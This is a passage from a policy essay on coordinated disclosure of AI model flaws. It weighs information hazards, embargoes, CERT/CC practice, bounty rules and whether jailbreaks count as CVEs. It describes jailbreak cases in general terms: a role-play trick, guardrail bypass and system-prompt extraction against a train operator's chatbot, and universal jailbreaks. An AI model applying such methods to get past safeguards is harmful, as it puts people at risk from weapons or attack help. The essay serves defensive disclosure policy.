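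Under the most sensible division, the customer would provide only what she alone can, such as her exact question, the product, the time and permission to look at the session. The developer would pay for the runs and the expert judgment, and developers would share the cost of checking flaws that might affect them all. If a company found even this too expensive, it could publish how many hours it spends on each report and what share of reports lead to a change, so that outsiders could properly test the objection for the first time.

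## The argument that shared reproductions spread dangerous information

A shared center could check a jailbreak once so that ten developers wouldn't each have to. But it would also hold a working method for getting past all ten companies' safeguards and send it to each of them. If someone stole or leaked the method before the developers could act, the reporting system would have given attackers a way past those safeguards.

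The objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A report is useful only if the recipient can reproduce the flaw.
2. A broad-scope system copies each report to many recipients.
3. Every copy can leak.
4. Developers fix models slowly, and the same flaw may work on other companies' models.
5. So sharing reports can help attackers before defenders are ready.

Child-safety organizations told Longpre and colleagues that they worried most about a reporting form accidentally distributing illegal material. Longpre and colleagues accept that collecting flaw information in one place creates a potential target for attackers. But the argument's conclusion, that developers should keep dangerous reports out of a shared system, is an inference, mainly from the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties.

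### What a reproduction can contain

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, are a *data hazard*. A general idea can be an *idea hazard* if a skilled person could work out the details alone. Pointing people to a dangerous possibility that is already public is an *attention hazard*, because it saves them from searching. Bostrom classified these risks but did not try to estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness. His paper provides terms for describing the objection, but no evidence that sharing flaw reports does more harm than good.

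A reproduction can contain three kinds of hazardous material:

- **The input that defeats a safeguard.** When a customer gets a drug recipe through the novel-writing trick, the input is the request with its fictional setting. Other people can reuse it, and a universal jailbreak would also work on questions that the reporter never asked.
- **The harmful output.** The recipe is dangerous even to someone who has no access to the chatbot. It also stays dangerous after the developer fixes the model.
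- **Material that is illegal to hold.** Sexual images of children are the main example. Each new copy can be a crime, even if no attacker ever sees it.

Many flaw reports contain nothing dangerous to share. Anyone can safely read a transcript in which a chatbot flatters a bad business plan or understates the danger of combining two drugs. Widening a program from jailbreaks to all flaws would therefore add many harmless reports. It would also bring in reports of abuse images, which a program for security vulnerabilities could reject as out of scope.

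### From one report to many copies

Longpre and Appel want every report to include steps for reproducing the flaw. These steps usually require the input and the model's settings, but not the output, because the developer can run the input and see the result. The reporter can therefore leave out any dangerous instructions the model produced.

Sometimes the reporter can leave out the input too, and give a session identifier that lets the developer look up the conversation. The report then contains no dangerous text. This works only for the company that holds the logs, since other developers need the input to test their own models. The need to share dangerous text is therefore greatest for flaws that transfer between models, which are also the most important ones to share.

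FLARE-AI could produce many copies of a report because it lets a reporter send it to dozens of recipients in one step. When a report names a model, the software adds the relevant recipients to the distribution list, although the reporter makes the final choice. But a program can accept reports of every kind of flaw without sending each one to everyone. For example, it could send a report containing dangerous information to one company and a report about a model's flattery to ten.

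The chance of a leak rises with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking a report during an embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten recipients and 33% for forty. The true value of *p* must vary a great deal between recipients such as a large developer's security team and a small volunteer database.

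A leak adds less danger if attackers would have found the method anyway. If they have a 50% chance of finding it on their own during the embargo, sharing it with ten recipients raises the chance that they get it by just under five percentage points and warns nine more developers.

Attackers could realistically discover the same flaws independently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. The result suggests that a competent attacker often doesn't need to wait for a leak, though this is less true of a jailbreak that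 took months of original research.

A dispute in June 2026 shows how a sensitive finding can spread to other companies. Amazon had found a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, to write proofs of concept for software attacks. The US government reportedly suspended access to the model over a jailbreak of this kind within days of its launch. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, said she had seen a copy of Amazon's findings. By her account, an expert at a separate company had seen them while the dispute was still going on, though this doesn't prove a leak, since someone entitled to share the document may have shown it to her.

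Moussouris's access was also useful. She said the findings did not involve mass exploitation of the model, and that the prompts were designed to support defensive security work. With stricter secrecy, the public would have had less reason to question a claim that helped take a product offline.

Refusing reports doesn't keep a method secret, because the person who found it already has it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers publish on X instead of signing a confidentiality agreement. They also cite a past warning from Anthropic that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may have a reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

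### When the exposure ends

In ordinary software, a patch is supposed to make the secret details of a flaw harmless. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that its models find in other people's code. The company aims to publish details after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever happens first.

Developers and researchers disagree about how long model fixes take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's view that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims could be true, since a classifier is usually quicker to train than the model itself. Neither side gives typical repair times, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish for each model.

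A company that runs a model on its own servers can protect every user at once by updating a classifier, whereas a software vendor has to wait for each online shop to install a patch. But software repairs are often slow too. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were probably recent, and projects may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. But Anthropic publishes details once the disclosure window closes, so the software industry already accepts that some embargoes end before a patch exists.

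Many model flaws take unusually little skill to exploit. CSET notes that flaws in machine-learning systems are often harder to identify precisely than ordinary software flaws but can be easy to exploit. An attacker may need considerable expertise to turn a software advisory into a working attack, but may only need to paste in some text to use a leaked jailbreak.

#### Models that nobody can recall

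The comparison with software is even weaker for open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and run. A developer can release a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have. Nobody can force a shop to install a software patch either, but its owner has a good reason to, because the flaw exposes the shop's own customers. Someone who downloaded a model to get help with a weapon has no reason to replace it with a safer one. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, adds that with capable open-weight models, disclosure programs have to consider modified versions that nobody controls.

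An embargo on a jailbreak for such a model has no natural end. The method will still work on old copies if the finder publishes after 90 days, and never publishing would make the embargo permanent. A delay can still give companies that host the model time to add classifiers, and it can help companies whose own models may share the weakness.

The leaked input probably helps people who have the model's weights less than this argument suggests, because they can retrain the model to stop refusing. The greater danger is that the same input also works on a stronger model that they can use only through a company's servers.

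#### Whether publicity speeds up fixes

Security researchers defend publication partly because it puts pressure on vendors. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using data on software vulnerabilities from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information site. They found that public disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, the average wait would be 100 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, the average wait would fall to 40 days.

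The result is good evidence that vendors respond to publicity, but it may not carry over to models. Arora and colleagues measured how soon a patch appeared, but a developer under pressure could announce a quick fix that blocks only the published wording of a jailbreak. Publication also helps software users protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature, while outsiders can't add a safeguard to a company's chatbot. A shop that suffers from a software flaw can complain to the vendor or change supplier, whereas the victims of a weapon built with a model's help may never have used that model.

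Governments can supply some of the missing pressure. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic opened an unpaid program for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, warn other affected developers, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why this program is open while Anthropic's program for jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons remains closed. This is their interpretation of the company's motives, but the order of events supports it.

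In that case, the news that a jailbreak existed created the pressure, and the public did not need the prompts. A developer's critics can usually get most of the benefit of publicity by naming the model, the type of danger and the date of the report, without revealing the method.

### A report of biological-weapons content

A biologist might find a jailbreak that gets one company's model to give detailed answers about biological weapons, and suspect that it works on other companies' models. If she sends the full transcript to ten developers and several public databases, she spreads both the jailbreak and the answers.

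The confidentiality agreement for OpenAI's private *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers every prompt, output, finding and message. OpenAI has kept the agreement for GPT-5.6. Such rules limit how many copies of a reproduction exist, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally unclear whether participants in these programs may warn another developer that a jailbreak they found also affects its models. If the agreement stops them, that developer's safeguards could stay vulnerable.

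Developers also have a channel of their own. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share three kinds of information:

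- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorized access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, strengthening safeguards and repairing their own systems. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that exchanging collections of jailbreaks had supported members' safety work. It also said that some of the tools the Forum plans to share are too sensitive to publish.

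This counts against the view that developers can't safely share reproductions at all, since competitors already share them. But the Forum has published no figures on the exchange, and the evidence comes from six large companies bound by one agreement, so it gives little support for sending the same material to dozens of recipients. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member, although the Forum intends to include more developers and is exploring exchanges with governments.

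The Forum justifies the narrow scope mainly by arguing that it makes sharing more useful. It says a vague mandate can overwhelm participants with low-value information while the people who need a particular warning never receive it. This reasoning is closer to the objection that broad reporting would produce a flood of reports than to a fear of leaks.

The biologist's best option would be to send each affected developer the input and settings, but not the answers, through a secure channel. Each developer could regenerate the answers on its own systems and have a specialist judge how dangerous they are. A public database would need to list only the model, the dates and the general type of danger.

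Leaving out the answers may make a report easier to ignore. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of harmful responses, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the redaction affected its response. He and Gleave suspect that developers may fear liability, because a record of a known danger could help prove negligence in court. A company with that worry could also use information hazards as an excuse to refuse reports.

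### Sexual images of children

A report about sexual images of children creates a legal problem even if every recipient keeps it secret. In many places, possessing such images is a strict-liability offense, so a person can commit it without bad intent. Longpre and colleagues warn that submitting the evidence may also be illegal, whether the images are real or synthetic. A researcher who attaches a picture to prove that an image generator can make it may break the law, and so may the organization that opens the file. Encryption and embargoes don't solve this, because copying the image is itself the offense.

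The child-safety experts who advised FLARE-AI's designers proposed a procedure with two tracks:

- **Evidence.** The reporter would send prompts and generated images to a specialist authority, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in the United Kingdom. FLARE-AI would give clear instructions for doing so.
- **Notice.** The reporter could separately send FLARE-AI a sanitized report without the sensitive material.

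Some of the experts wanted to remove or limit the free-text boxes in the sanitized report, because a detailed description might also count as distribution. The form would then record little more than which model was affected and that someone had flagged a risk.

FLARE-AI adopted the evidence track and closed the other track, so its form only points the reporter to the authorities. This guidance also appears when a reporter selects a related category, such as harm to children or human rights, because people may classify the same case differently. Developers had asked for repeated checks, including a confirmation just before submission that the reporter had attached nothing illegal. These checks matter because a reporter can answer the opening question wrongly.

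The blocking rule is simple and probably the safest choice for a new tool, but it has a serious drawback. FLARE-AI does not tell the developer of the image generator even that its product can make these images, so the developer must rely on the authority or the reporter for a warning. Google instead sends reporters from its bounty program to its own channel for illegal content.

The developer would at least learn from a sanitized notice which model to examine, and several notices about one model would suggest that the problem was widespread. Without the prompt, the developer would have to find the weakness itself, and careless testing could create more illegal images. Even so, if lawyers confirmed that a notice with no description was lawful, the two-track procedure would be better than a complete block. The legal danger is a compelling reason to keep the evidence out of a general reporting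 system, but it is a much weaker argument against notifying the developer.

### What safer sharing costs

Most of the ways to make sharing safer also make a flaw harder for someone to reproduce.

| Measure | Danger it reduces | Cost to reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Redact the report | Harmful answers or working inputs spread with the report | If the input is missing, only a developer with the logs can easily repeat the test |
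| Give recipients different levels of access | Organizations that don't need the method receive it | Databases and outside researchers can't check the claim |
| Delay publication | Attackers learn the method before developers respond | Outsiders must wait, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then |
| Avoid central storage | An intruder steals many reports at once | Nobody can retrieve a report that its recipients have lost |

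Redacting only the output takes the least away from a report. Removing the input as well makes the report much safer to circulate, but mainly addresses what Bostrom calls the data hazard. Explaining the general trick may still give a skilled attacker the idea, and announcing that a certain model has a biological jailbreak may attract attention to it.

FLARE-AI's designers describe access controls that give developers the full technical details but give incident databases only public information. Someone still has to decide which developers are affected and which reports are dangerous enough to restrict. Anthropic has acknowledged that the field has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and has begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared standard for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to develop similar standards for other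 catastrophic risks. Without such a standard, one developer might send a jailbreak to every competitor while another treats the same one as routine.

Longpre and Appel would let their proposed center set the delay before publication and handle requests for more time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also favor a limited embargo, but they would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential even after it ends. The finder could then describe the work in general terms and take credit for it. Keeping these details confidential seems right for weapons information, but other researchers could never repeat the test from the published account. An independent body could reduce this problem by checking the jailbreak during the embargo and publishing its verdict.

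Total silence also has risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary may conclude that the secret is worth pursuing. A short, routine notice would probably attract less interest than a public fight over whether a researcher may speak.

Avoiding central storage is the measure that FLARE-AI's designers adopted most fully. They warn that a central collection could attract attackers looking for unpatched vulnerabilities, and that people could abuse the distribution tools without good access controls. FLARE-AI therefore stores nothing by default. But recipients keep their own copies, some received by email, so a report sent to ten organizations exists in at least ten places. The designers also describe ways for recipients to retrieve reports and export them in bulk, which seems to require someone to store them.

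The center that Longpre and Appel propose would almost certainly need to keep records to manage an embargo. It could limit the damage from a break-in by recording only the affected model and the flaw's date, severity and type, and leaving the inputs that reproduce it with the affected developers. An intruder would then learn which models had unresolved flaws but would still have to work out how to exploit them.

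## The argument that publicly known jailbreaks need no coordination

Redaction and access controls can't keep a jailbreak secret once someone has posted it on a forum, but a reporting program may still be able to do something useful with it.

Coordination gives defenders time to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. A publicly posted jailbreak leaves no such time, because attackers can read the post as soon as the developer can. A formal report would therefore give the developer no new information and protect nobody, and staff would spend their time recording a jailbreak that thousands of people had already tried.

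This argument has no named author and is an inference from the purpose of an embargo. Google's bounty rules come closest to it and also suggest a related one, that a jailbreak gives attackers nothing if it only produces information they could easily find elsewhere.

### Google's rules on known issues and available information

In 2023, Google published criteria for reports about its AI products. It excluded jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session and ruled out rewards for issues it already knew about. It also excluded harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already make possible. Its examples were finding a vulnerability in open-source software that public scanning tools could detect, and getting an answer to a harmful question that is already online.

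Google has since moved its AI products into a separate bounty. When Longpre and colleagues surveyed Google's rules, three of its four categories of prompt attack were in scope, but Google sent content violations to other channels, so it still excluded ordinary jailbreaks. The other two rules are evidence of Google's position in 2023 and may not match its current one.

The rule on known issues supports the argument less than it seems to, because Google doesn't know about every public jailbreak. One could circulate for weeks on a Portuguese-language forum that nobody at Google reads, and a person who reported it would be telling the company something new. The rule also concerns rewards, and a forwarded link can be useful even though paying for it would be a poor use of a bounty.

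The rule on available information is based on the sound idea that a jailbreak matters only as far as it adds to what an attacker can already do. Anthropic applies the same idea in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. If a jailbreak takes attackers no further than their existing tools, Anthropic stops scoring and rates it "informational", the lowest rating.

The idea is hard to apply. Suppose a reporter tests the novel-writing trick by asking for a drug recipe that any search engine would find. The recipe reveals nothing new, but the same trick may also produce answers that no search engine would. A careful reporter might even choose a mild example to avoid spreading anything dangerous. If staff judged the report by its sample output, they would discard a working method for getting past the safeguards.

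What counts as available also changes with time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, Anthropic would have rated the jailbreak as serious. The same result today would show no capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Availability also matters only for output that helps an attacker. When the pharmacy chatbot understates the danger of combining two drugs, the correct warning is probably easy to find online, but that doesn't help a customer who trusted the chatbot.

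### What publication ends

An embargo is one of at least six things that coordination can provide.

| Function | What it achieves | After the jailbreak is public |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | Keeps the method from attackers while developers work | Ends |
| Verification | Establishes whether the method works, on which models and how often | Still needed, but easier |
| Notice to other developers | Warns companies whose models may have the same weakness | Still needed by those that missed the post |
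| Notice to businesses that build on the model | Lets them restrict a tool or warn customers | More urgent |
| Tracking of fixes | Shows which developers have responded and whether the flaw comes back | More urgent |
| Public record | Gives users one reliable account | Useful if the existing accounts are poor |

CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* lists the actions a coordinator may take on a case, including technical analysis, reproduction, notifying vendors, giving advice and publishing. A coordinator can take any of these actions even when a jailbreak is already public.

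A publicly posted jailbreak is easier to verify because anyone can paste the prompt into a chatbot, but people may still disagree about the result. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026), Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. A business using the model might not know which claim to believe, but an independent tester could have tried the method and published the result.

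The argument assumes that developers will see a public post about a jailbreak. Suppose ten developers have models with the same weakness, and each has a 90% chance of noticing the post within a week. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten notice is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one will probably miss it. In practice the chances aren't independent, since everyone tends to notice a famous jailbreak and hardly anyone notices an obscure one. Notifying developers therefore adds little for a famous jailbreak but a lot for an obscure one, which some attackers may be using even though few developers have seen it.

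Businesses that build on a model are much less likely to notice a public jailbreak. The pharmacy chain has no one reading jailbreak forums, but it could restrict a tool the same day if warned. CSET's *Securing AI* argues that vulnerability disclosures mainly inform vendors and should do more for the users of machine-learning systems. It also favors disclosures with working demonstrations, partly because these systems are often tailored to their users, and a business may not know whether it is exposed until it tries the attack. Once a prompt is public, a coordinator can pass it on without much fear of a leak.

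FLARE-AI could help with these warnings. Carnegie Mellon University says that experts at CERT/CC and a related team for AI incidents will review the reports they receive through it. If a report warrants it, they will arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators (companies that build other companies' technology into their products).

Tracking also becomes more important, because a posted prompt stays online for anyone to try on the next version of the model. A developer can add the prompt to its automated tests in a few minutes, but its customers can't see whether it has.

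The complaint about paperwork is weaker for public jailbreaks than for secret ones, because nobody has to negotiate a publication date, sign a confidentiality agreement or decide who may see the method. A useful notice could consist of a link to the post, a list of the models tested, and the share of attempts that worked.

### How CERT/CC handles flaws that are already public

CERT/CC's own practice gives the argument some support. When a report arrives, its analysts ask whether a viable report of the flaw's details is already public. If it is, CERT/CC declines the case unless all three of these conditions hold:

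- More than one vendor is responsible for the flaw.
- The flaw is "super effective" for attackers, meaning that they can automate the attack and gain a lot from each success.
- The flaw has a significant impact on public safety.

These conditions determine whether a third party should step in. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that the organization may decline even valid reports because they are not severe or because it lacks the time.

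CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises participants to end the embargo immediately when an unfixed flaw becomes public and to publish whatever guidance they have. The vendor should also speed up the repair. Even acknowledging that it is working on the problem can help the organizations that run its software to adjust. The vendor therefore still has to do all the same work after a flaw becomes public, but in less time.

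Details of a flaw may also leak after CERT/CC has accepted a case. CERT/CC then has to decide whether to publish its own advisory. Under the example policy in its *Coordinator Publication Decision*, the answer depends on how the vendor has behaved and whether attackers are using the flaw. The table shows the policy when a method of attack is already public and an advisory would improve on the existing information.

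| Vendor's response | No evidence of attacks | Attackers are using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Has a fix ready | Don't publish | Publish |
| Is working on a fix | Don't publish | Publish |
| Refuses or doesn't reply | Publish | Publish |

If good information is already available in several places, CERT/CC publishes only when attackers are using the flaw and the vendor won't cooperate. This is consistent with the most sensible part of the objection, that a coordinator shouldn't spend time repeating what everyone knows. But CERT/CC first checks how good the public information is, whereas the objection assumes it is good enough.

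CERT/CC has also dealt with a widely known weakness in machine learning. Classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors, can misclassify an input that someone has altered in a carefully chosen way. Researchers had studied such inputs for years before CERT/CC issued a note about them. The updated web edition of *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes the problem of deciding whom to contact. The researchers who developed the method couldn't repair other people's products, and CERT/CC had no easy way to learn which products contained such a model.

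Publicity alone may not be enough, because companies may not realize that a public finding applies to them, especially if they don't know how a supplier trained the model inside their product. But coordination may not reach these companies either, because the coordinator may not know whom to warn. CERT/CC suggests that publicity can help here, since an advisory may prompt companies the coordinator didn't know about to come forward.

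All these decisions depend on knowing whether a flaw is public. Developers and coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a reporter has published a flaw, or is about to, in order to set priorities. Of the 12 reporting systems in the survey, only CERT/CC and Google ask for this on their forms. Staff at the other ten would have to search for the jailbreak or write back to the reporter. Until they did, a jailbreak that was already spreading could sit in the same queue as one known only to the reporter.

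### Three jailbreaks

The argument is strongest for a role-play prompt that has circulated on forums for months, such as the novel-writing trick, when it yields only a drug recipe that is already online. The trick may work on several companies' chatbots, but attackers gain little from a recipe they could look up, so CERT/CC would almost certainly decline the case. Developers have probably seen dozens of versions of the prompt. They should add it to their tests and link later reports to a single entry, but a coordinator who emailed ten companies about it would mostly waste their time.

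The argument doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak that only one researcher knows, because an embargo is still fully useful. The researcher should normally contact the developer first, since CERT/CC usually declines a case if the reporter hasn't tried to reach any vendor. If somebody else independently reports the same method, CERT/CC advises the vendor to reconsider the embargo and perhaps move faster, because the flaw is evidently easy to find. Such second reports seem likely, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave say people can find many universal jailbreaks by combining public techniques. The method may not stay secret for long, so the developer should use the embargo to identify which other companies need a warning.

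The argument is weakest for a public technique that works on several developers' models. Suppose someone posts a method that gets four companies' models to write software for attacking hospital networks, and the software is better than anything public tools can produce. Attackers could automate the method, gain a lot from each success, and endanger patients. The case would probably meet all of CERT/CC's conditions for taking on a public flaw. Each company would have to check whether the method worked on its own model, and the businesses that rent those models would need a warning. If one company found a good way to block the method, a coordinator could pass it on to the other three, which might otherwise spend days working it out separately.

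### The jailbreak behind the Fable 5 suspension

A reported jailbreak contributed to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on the model on June 12, three days after its launch, because it had learned of the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model for everyone.

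The case bears more directly on the claim that a jailbreak doesn't matter if other tools can do the same thing. It is not a direct test of the argument about posted jailbreaks, because Anthropic doesn't describe the method as public in its account.

Anthropic found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same software vulnerabilities as those in Amazon's report. The report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could produce it, even Claude Haiku 4.5. The report would have been out of scope under the reasoning of Google's 2023 rule.

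The report still changed a lot. Fable 5 stayed offline until July 1. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it began working with other companies on the severity scale. Some of these changes were probably responses to the government more than to the jailbreak itself, since Anthropic considered the behavior routine defensive work.

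Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. It says that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This is some independent support for the safeguards, but it doesn't confirm the comparison with other models.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the suspension is a good argument for verification. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it was not certain. A coordinator could have made sure that Anthropic and the government had the same document, and arranged for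 someone independent to try the same tasks on other models. Officials might still have acted before the results came in, but they would have had a way to check how much the jailbreak added to what other models could already do.

### Paying only for new and universal jailbreaks

A company can take a middle position between ignoring public jailbreaks and paying for every one by rewarding only jailbreaks that are new, universal, and useful in a field where misuse could be catastrophic, such as biological weapons. OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties work roughly this way.

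This is a sensible way to spend a bounty, because nobody can earn money by copying a forum post. It also directs the money toward the worst weaknesses. Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the most worrying kind and says narrow ones, which unlock only specific harmful behavior, are typically low to moderate in severity.

However, novelty is a poor test of which reports deserve attention. On Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score if it is already public. Anthropic adds this to the scores for capability gain, breadth and ease of use, so a jailbreak's total rises when someone posts it, if nothing else changes. A program that accepted only new jailbreaks would start rejecting reports of a jailbreak just as it became more dangerous.

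Universality is a better test, but it can miss serious flaws. A narrow jailbreak might get a model to reveal one previously unknown vulnerability in software that millions of people use. Anthropic allows for this by letting assessors raise the final rating when a single output is severe enough.

Universality also differs from transfer, which is whether a jailbreak works on other models. None of the four measures on Anthropic's scale covers how many developers' models share a weakness, so a narrow jailbreak that worked on models from five companies could get a low rating and still require five separate repairs.

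A bounty for new jailbreaks also depends on somebody keeping a record of the public ones. To refuse payment fairly, staff would need to know which prompts were already circulating, when they first appeared, and which models they worked on.

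## The argument that flaw programs weaken the meaning of security vulnerability

A record of known jailbreaks, with dates and affected models, would look much like the CVE list of software vulnerabilities. Some security practitioners don't want jailbreaks, hallucinations or biased answers on that list. They argue that the word "vulnerability" signals urgency only if its meaning stays narrow. A security team that learns of a vulnerability knows roughly what to do and how quickly. If the same word also covers a chatbot's rude reply, the team may react more slowly to a leak of prescriptions, and it will spend hours on problems that are someone else's responsibility.

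### What the label sets in motion

Suppose a researcher finds a hole in the software behind the pharmacy's chatbot that lets anyone read a stranger's prescriptions. If the software's maker agrees that the hole is a vulnerability, it will usually be given a CVE identifier. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an organization that makes an identifier public has 72 hours to publish a record of the vulnerability. The US National Vulnerability Database can then add standard details, which Cattell and colleagues say include the names of the affected products, the type of weakness, and a severity score under CVSS. A pharmacy chain can use these details to check automatically whether it runs the affected software, and many companies set repair deadlines by the severity score.

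The label can also have legal consequences. As Cattell and colleagues note, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act obliges software manufacturers to run a coordinated disclosure process. From September 11, 2026, the Act also requires them to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product. A complaint about a rude chatbot wouldn't trigger this duty, which depends on real attacks. A jailbreak that criminals were using would be a harder case. If a regulator treated it as a vulnerability, the manufacturer would have a day to report it. The Act therefore gives companies a new reason to care which flaws are called vulnerabilities, and perhaps to resist the label.

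The system for cataloging security vulnerabilities is already under strain. Security Boulevard's *AI models security risks* (2026) reported in April that NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, had limited its analysis because of the number of submissions. By August, GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 identifiers that year, and CISA was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). The CVE Program's notes from a July forum (2026) record participants' complaints about "more bug reports framed as vulnerabilities" and more reports with no demonstrated effect on security.

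These complaints are decent evidence that mislabeled reports waste security teams' time, although they mostly concern ordinary software. They are weaker evidence that a longer list makes the label useless. Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security told the same forum that CVE exists to solve a naming problem, and that only a small fraction of entries need urgent action. Ray Carney of Tenable, another security company, added that organizations can't tell from a CVE record what to fix first. If security teams already rely on more than the label to decide what is urgent, a few doubtful entries would do less damage than the argument implies.

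### Practitioners who want a narrow term

The clearest statement of the argument is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from September 2025. It divides proposed CVEs for models into three groups. Some describe faults in the software around the model, which deserve a CVE for that software. Others describe tampering with a model or its training data on the way to the user, which companies can usually track better by checking where their files came from. The rest describe statistical behavior, such as bias, memorized training data or susceptibility to misleading inputs. NVIDIA argues that calling these "model vulnerabilities" dilutes the purpose of CVEs.

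NVIDIA would ask two questions before anyone assigns a CVE to a model:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

For almost every proposed entry, NVIDIA answers no to both. It allows one possible exception, a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behavior. The poisoned model is a distinct file that users can look for and remove.

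The CVE Program's rules partly support this position. They advise against treating a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection method as a vulnerability, and most jailbreaks seem to fit that description. They also recommend separate identifiers for products that don't share the vulnerable code, so if jailbreaks did count as vulnerabilities, one that worked on eight developers' models could need eight identifiers.

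However, NVIDIA's claim that CVEs exist to track fixable weaknesses doesn't match the CVE rules, which recommend an identifier whether or not a fix exists. The rules also forbid basing the decision solely on whether a product uses AI. They tell organizations that can't decide after a reasonable effort to lean toward assigning an identifier. The official test is therefore whether a problem affects security, which excludes some model flaws but includes some that a vendor can't patch.

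In a reply signed "mldangelo", a developer who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, applied a similar standard to a real report. In December 2025, the security firm Pen Test Partners announced four security issues in the public chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. Its testers got past the chatbot's guardrails by editing earlier messages in the conversation, extracted its system prompt, made it return code that ran in their own browser, and found that it accepted invented conversation numbers. The developer considered only the browser problem a clear security bug, and a minor one. To call the rest vulnerabilities, the developer would have wanted to see the testers read another customer's booking, issue a refund, or otherwise cross a security boundary.

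In *Assume Breach When Building AI Apps* (2024), Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, also denies that jailbreaks are vulnerabilities, but for a different reason. He thinks people will always find more of them. He points out that an event at DEF CON collected over 17,000 jailbreaking conversations without noticeably changing how often people discover new ones. He recommends that companies assume any assistant can be jailbroken and limit what it can reach. His argument that cataloging jailbreaks is futile doesn't depend on how "vulnerability" is defined.

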